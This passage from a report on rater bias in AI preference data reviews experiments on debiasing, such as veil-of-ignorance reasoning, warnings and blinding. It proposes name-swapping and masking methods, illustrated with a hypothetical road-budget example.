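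In the new experiment, 49 pairs of business students negotiated a settlement, with part of a course grade at stake. Before negotiating, the students in 23 of the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Without the list, plaintiffs' predictions of the judge's award were on average $21,783 higher than defendants', and nine of 26 pairs (35%) failed to settle. With it, the difference was $4,676, and one of 23 pairs (4%) failed to settle. With so few pairs, the true effect could be a good deal smaller. The instructions also mentioned that judges' awards tend to disappoint both sides, and some students may have adjusted their predictions for that reason alone.

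A rater could do the equivalent by writing down the best reason for choosing the other answer before making a final choice. Wu's experiment showed that people's explanations can be unreliable, but here the explanation matters less than the search for it. An eastern rater who has to look for merits in the western budget may find some. But the students were biased because they had a stake in the case, and the exercise may work less well against loyalty to a group.

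Experience doesn't replace such exercises. Spamann (2024) cites evidence that practicing lawyers' predictions about their own cases lean toward their side, although lawyers partly choose which side to work for.

Crowd workers' opinions can bias their judgments in a similar way. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, proposed measuring this bias by comparing workers' views on a topic with the labels they give to texts about it. In a fuller study in 2019, the same researchers had workers decide whether statements were neutral or opinionated. Workers were more likely to call a statement neutral if they agreed with it, and experienced workers showed this bias too. The researchers also tried several remedies, including reminding workers of their own bias, and concluded that the bias can be reduced. This result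 is more encouraging than the one for litigants, perhaps because a worker who is reminded can check a sentence for loaded words, while there is no similar check for which district deserves the money.

The most striking success of a warning was unplanned and comes from basketball. In May 2007 the press widely reported Price and Wolfers's finding of racial bias in referees' foul calls. In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2018), Pope, Price and Wolfers compared the seasons before and after the publicity. The bias had continued after the period covered by the original data, but it disappeared after the press coverage and did not return in the seasons they studied, up to 2010. They concluded that the referees most likely changed how they made decisions after learning of the bias.

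This is the only test of a warning described here that followed people for years. But every referee heard the news at about the same time, so there was no comparison group, and something else could have changed in those seasons. Besides being warned, referees now knew from the publicity that outsiders were counting their calls by race, whereas the litigants learned about their bias in private and nobody was going to check on them afterward.

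A developer could imitate this by telling raters that it measures match effects and will share the results. The results would be informative for the whole pool but mostly not for individual raters. A rater who picks the in-group's answer 55% of the time is 5 percentage points from neutral, and a rate based on 100 comparisons has a standard error of about 5 points. That many comparisons is therefore too few to reliably distinguish such a rater from an impartial one.

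### Imagining not knowing one's position

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people could find fair principles for a society by choosing them behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would have in it. Someone who might turn out to be rich or poor has no reason to favor one group over the other. People already know who they are, so experimenters usually ask them to imagine that they don't.

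Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, had participants use veil-of-ignorance reasoning before they faced an ordinary moral choice. Participants then more often chose the option that would do the most good in total in two moral dilemmas, in a policy question about self-driving cars, and in a real donation to one of two charities. The effect lasted at least until the next question, and neither generic perspective-taking nor anchoring on the earlier answer explained it.

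Many of these participants had no group to favor, so more utilitarian choices aren't necessarily less biased. A later study by Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, is closer to the problem of in-group favoritism. During the pandemic, the researchers asked whether hospitals short of ventilators should give priority to younger patients. Older participants opposed this, but came to support it when asked which policy they would want if they didn't know whether they were younger or older. This eliminated the self-serving bias. The researchers found this with 414 participants and again with 1,276.

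In this report's terms, the imagined veil removed a match effect between the participant's age and the patient's. Older participants might have opposed the policy out of concern for themselves or out of loyalty to older people, and the result doesn't show which motive the veil overcame. The result also covers only one question, which has a fairly clear answer behind the veil, since someone with an equal chance of being either patient can expect to live longer if doctors save the younger one.

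A rater who imagined having an equal chance of being any resident of the city would not always choose an equal split. If 80% of residents are eastern, the rater has an 80% chance of being one of them, so a purely self-interested rater would prefer to repair the eastern roads unless repairs would help each western resident more than four times as much as each eastern resident. This choice is impartial in Rawls's sense, and it takes account of how badly people need the road, which pooled choices largely fail to do. But the instruction may not produce the equal treatment of the two districts that a developer might expect.

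The veil of ignorance may also add little when the chooser has nothing to gain. *Economics of the community mechanism* describes an experiment by Kameda and colleagues in which participants divided payoffs among three other people. Many paid attention to whoever would get the least, even though nobody had mentioned a veil. A paid rater is in a similar position, except that one of the districts may be the rater's own.

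In *The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement*, Duan, Ho and Yin (2022) tested a more concrete exercise. Crowd workers estimated the risk that real criminal defendants would commit another crime. After making an estimate, some workers also judged an invented defendant who was identical except for being Black instead of white, or the reverse, and could then revise their first answer. Other workers spent at least 15 more seconds on the case, considered reasons for the opposite conclusion, or received one of several kinds of feedback.

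The researchers looked separately at cases that had produced strong in-group bias in earlier data. In 17 of 1,000 cases, the shares of Black and white raters who predicted a new crime differed by at least 50 percentage points, and in all 17, each group was more lenient toward defendants of its own race. With only ten raters of each race per case, chance alone could produce that many large differences, but they would not all be in the same direction.

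On these cases, the design of the task significantly affected how fairly workers treated Black and white defendants. As an example, Duan and colleagues single out feedback from a statistical model that they had constrained to make equally many false alarms for both races, not the exercise with the swapped race. This kind of feedback requires a model that is already fair, which is what the developer in the road budget example is still trying to build.

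### Withholding a person's position

Experimenters can sometimes actually hide who benefits by assigning people a position only after they have judged. In a 1995 version of the lawsuit experiment, some participants learned whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant before reading the case, and others only after reading it and predicting the award. Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* that the design relies on the idea that it should be easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate later. When participants knew their roles from the start, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned them late.

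Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Settlements were again less common when participants knew their roles first, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis that included the new data favored the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication successful. In their data, knowing one's role reduced settlements only by changing how much weight people gave to each side's legal arguments. If that is right, a developer who hides who benefits should do so before raters start reading.

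In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied the veil of ignorance in experiments on choosing rules for an AI system. They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies and analyzed data from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game with three computer bots that appeared to be other people. The four players had fields with different densities of trees, and the researchers promised a bigger bonus for a bigger harvest.

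Each participant chose the rule an AI assistant would follow in deciding which players to help. One rule was to help the players who were worst off. The other was to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with the best fields. Participants in the control group knew which field was theirs when they chose, while those behind the veil found out only afterward.

In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that participants behind the veil were more likely to choose the rule that helps the worst-off.

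| Study | What was distinctive | Participants analyzed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version, with the harvest shown as a chart | 209 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 776 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Participants moved a figure around and harvested in real time | 707 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 213 | 4.5 |
| 5 | The rules were called only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 196 | Not significant |

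If 40% of the control group chose to help the worst-off (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 63% did so behind the veil. The first study's odds ratio of 9.3 would mean 86%, but its confidence interval is very wide, from 2.7 to 37.6, so the two large studies are a better guide.

These participants seem to have given up some money on average. Behind the veil they were equally likely to get any of the four fields, so the rule that collected the most trees also gave them the highest expected harvest. Some may have wanted insurance against getting a bad field, but in the first study attitudes to risk explained only 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice explained 51.2%. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants gave their explanations after choosing, and someone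 who has just chosen to help the worst-off will naturally describe the choice as fair. Fairness also doesn't easily explain Study 4, where participants behind the veil more often helped the worst-off even when the other players were bots, which can't benefit from fairness.

The fifth study suggests that the veil's effect depends on how the rules are described. When participants saw charts of what each rule would do but no description in words, the veil had no significant effect on their choices, though the study was small enough to have missed a moderate effect. Participants behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often than the control group did, so the veil may have changed their reasoning but not their choices.

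After the game, Weidinger and colleagues gave each participant a new random field and asked which rule they would choose for another, hypothetical round. The researchers were most interested in participants whose first choice would now cost them money. In study 2, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off stuck with that rule, compared with 30% in the control group. Among those who had chosen the rule that collected the most trees, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group stuck with it.

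This may not mean that the veil made anyone more committed. Control participants who faced this test had chosen to help the worst-off while they were badly off themselves, so many probably chose out of self-interest and switched when their interest changed. Participants behind the veil couldn't choose the rule for that reason. The result shows that choices made behind a veil are less tied to a person's position, but the study took participants about 11 minutes, so it can't show how long this lasts.

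The result doesn't apply directly to raters, because the participants chose a general rule instead of rating responses. They also had no social groups to be loyal to, so the veil removed the motive of personal gain, which most paid raters don't have anyway. The method of withholding information carries over best. The researchers hadn't told participants their field, so participants didn't have to pretend not to know it.

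### Swapping names in preference data

A developer can keep eastern raters from favoring the east by hiding which answer helps it. The simplest way is to call the districts "District X" and "District Y", assign the labels at random for each comparison, and restore the real names before training.

Sometimes the text reads badly without real names. The developer can then write each comparison in two versions with the names swapped, and show each rater one version at random. Suppose every rater is eastern, b is 0.5, and the first text is better written than the second by 0.4:

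| Version | Raters who pick the first text |
|---|---|
| First text helps the east, second helps the west | 71.1% |
| First text helps the west, second helps the east | 47.5% |
| Average | 59.3% |

Favoritism helps the first text in one version and hurts it in the other. The average corresponds to a gap of 0.38, close to the true 0.40, even though the pool has no western raters.

After swapping the names, the developer also has to use the 59.3% average as the label for both versions. Raters chose the pro-eastern answer 71.1% of the time in the first version and 52.5% in the second, so a reward model trained on their unadjusted choices would still learn to favor the east. With the average, the label is the same whichever district benefits, so the labels don't teach the reward model to give weight to the name.

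A cheaper method uses data the developer already has. For every recorded choice, the developer adds a copy that swaps the names but keeps the same text as the winner. Each name then wins and loses equally often. Raters' favoritism still affects which texts win, but if the pro-eastern texts don't otherwise differ from the pro-western ones, the favoritism only adds noise.

Unlike reweighting, name-swapping doesn't require a record of anyone's group. It also works against a bias that all raters share, such as favoritism toward a higher-status eastern district, while recruiting a more varied pool of raters would not remove that bias. Name-swapping can't remove a bias that the language model acquired before anyone rated its answers, although training the reward model on copies with swapped names would teach it to ignore the names.

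Giving each rater a mix of versions may also help a little, since participants in experiments by Enock and colleagues showed less favoritism when they saw abuse aimed at both sides.

Hiding who benefits is difficult in practice mainly because other details can identify the group. Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023), in *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, describe cases where hiding information works, such as orchestras that hired more women after musicians began to audition behind a screen. They also describe an algorithm that chose patients for extra medical care without using their race. It estimated how ill patients were from the cost of their past care. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores.

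Human raters can use such clues too. A local can identify District X from a budget that mentions a street near the river or a particular school. If eastern raters guessed the district correctly three times out of four, about half of their favoritism would remain after masking. Before relying on masking, a developer could ask some raters to guess which district is which.

### When raters need the hidden information

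Hiding the district names keeps raters from acting on loyalty, but it also keeps them from using what they know about the districts. When only easterners know about the flooded clinic road, a model trained on ratings from an evenly split pool that sees the real names still learns half of the pro-eastern budget's advantage. If the budgets are labeled only "District X" and "District Y", no rater can use that knowledge, and the model learns none of the advantage.

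Hertwig and colleagues give an example where ignoring gender harms the people it is supposed to protect. Women are less likely to reoffend than men with similar records, so a risk assessment that ignores gender overestimates women's risk. Taking gender into account would keep fewer women in jail before trial without making the public less safe.

For some prompts, the best answer depends on which group is named. A rater can't judge advice about fasting during Ramadan after a program has replaced "Muslim" with "Christian". A comment containing a slur may be hateful from an outsider but not from a member of the group the slur refers to. A reasonable rule is to swap names only if the swap shouldn't change which answer is better. Applying the rule takes judgment, and for political questions that judgment may be as disputed as the rating. Someone who believes one party has a worse record on corruption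 will not accept that the two parties' names are interchangeable.

For the road budget, a developer could collect local knowledge in a separate step before raters choose. Residents of both districts would report relevant facts, such as the flooding. Someone would check these reports and add them to the descriptions of District X and District Y, and masked raters would then choose. The developer has to ask residents of both districts, or it will learn only about flooding in the east. The facts also have to be general enough that a local rater can't identify the district by recognizing the clinic.

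### What to ask raters for

Many datasets are built by asking raters for their own preferences instead of impartial judgments. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues asked trained raters which of four responses they preferred, because the researchers wanted to record how people's preferences differ. An instruction to be impartial might have hidden some of those differences. A developer who trains a single model on such data still has to decide what to do about favoritism, but can do so when combining the ratings and keep the original preferences on record.

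If raters supply evidence about a fact, such as which split would prevent more accidents, the developer should ask them about accidents, not preferences. Hiding who benefits is useful here if raters have all the relevant facts. If raters have authority, the developer can legitimately ask which split they want, but should not hide the names, because people can't vote for their own district without knowing which one it is. The developer could also ask such raters which split would be fair to everyone, as voters sometimes ask themselves, but that is a different question and will get different answers. If raters stand in for the designers, the designers should write down the rule they want raters to apply, because a general appeal to fairness leaves raters guessing.

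The harvesting game suggests a way to choose that rule. Residents could choose one for raters to follow, such as repairing the most dangerous roads first or helping the most people per dollar, before anyone works out which district would gain. Favoritism could return when raters apply the rule, since eastern raters may consider their own roads more dangerous, but accident records can settle such disagreements.

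Whichever question a developer picks, all raters should understand it the same way. Raters could read "Which answer is better?" as "Which do you want?" or as "Which is fair?" If easterners in an evenly split pool read it the first way and westerners the second, nothing offsets the easterners' favoritism, and the model learns a gap of 0.25 in favor of the east.

Developers could test the wording by randomly assigning different versions to raters within each district. Detecting an improvement would take far more data than detecting favoritism itself. If the match effect is 10 percentage points under the usual wording and 5 under a better one, reliably detecting the difference would take about 3,100 independent choices from each district under each wording, or roughly 12,500 in all.
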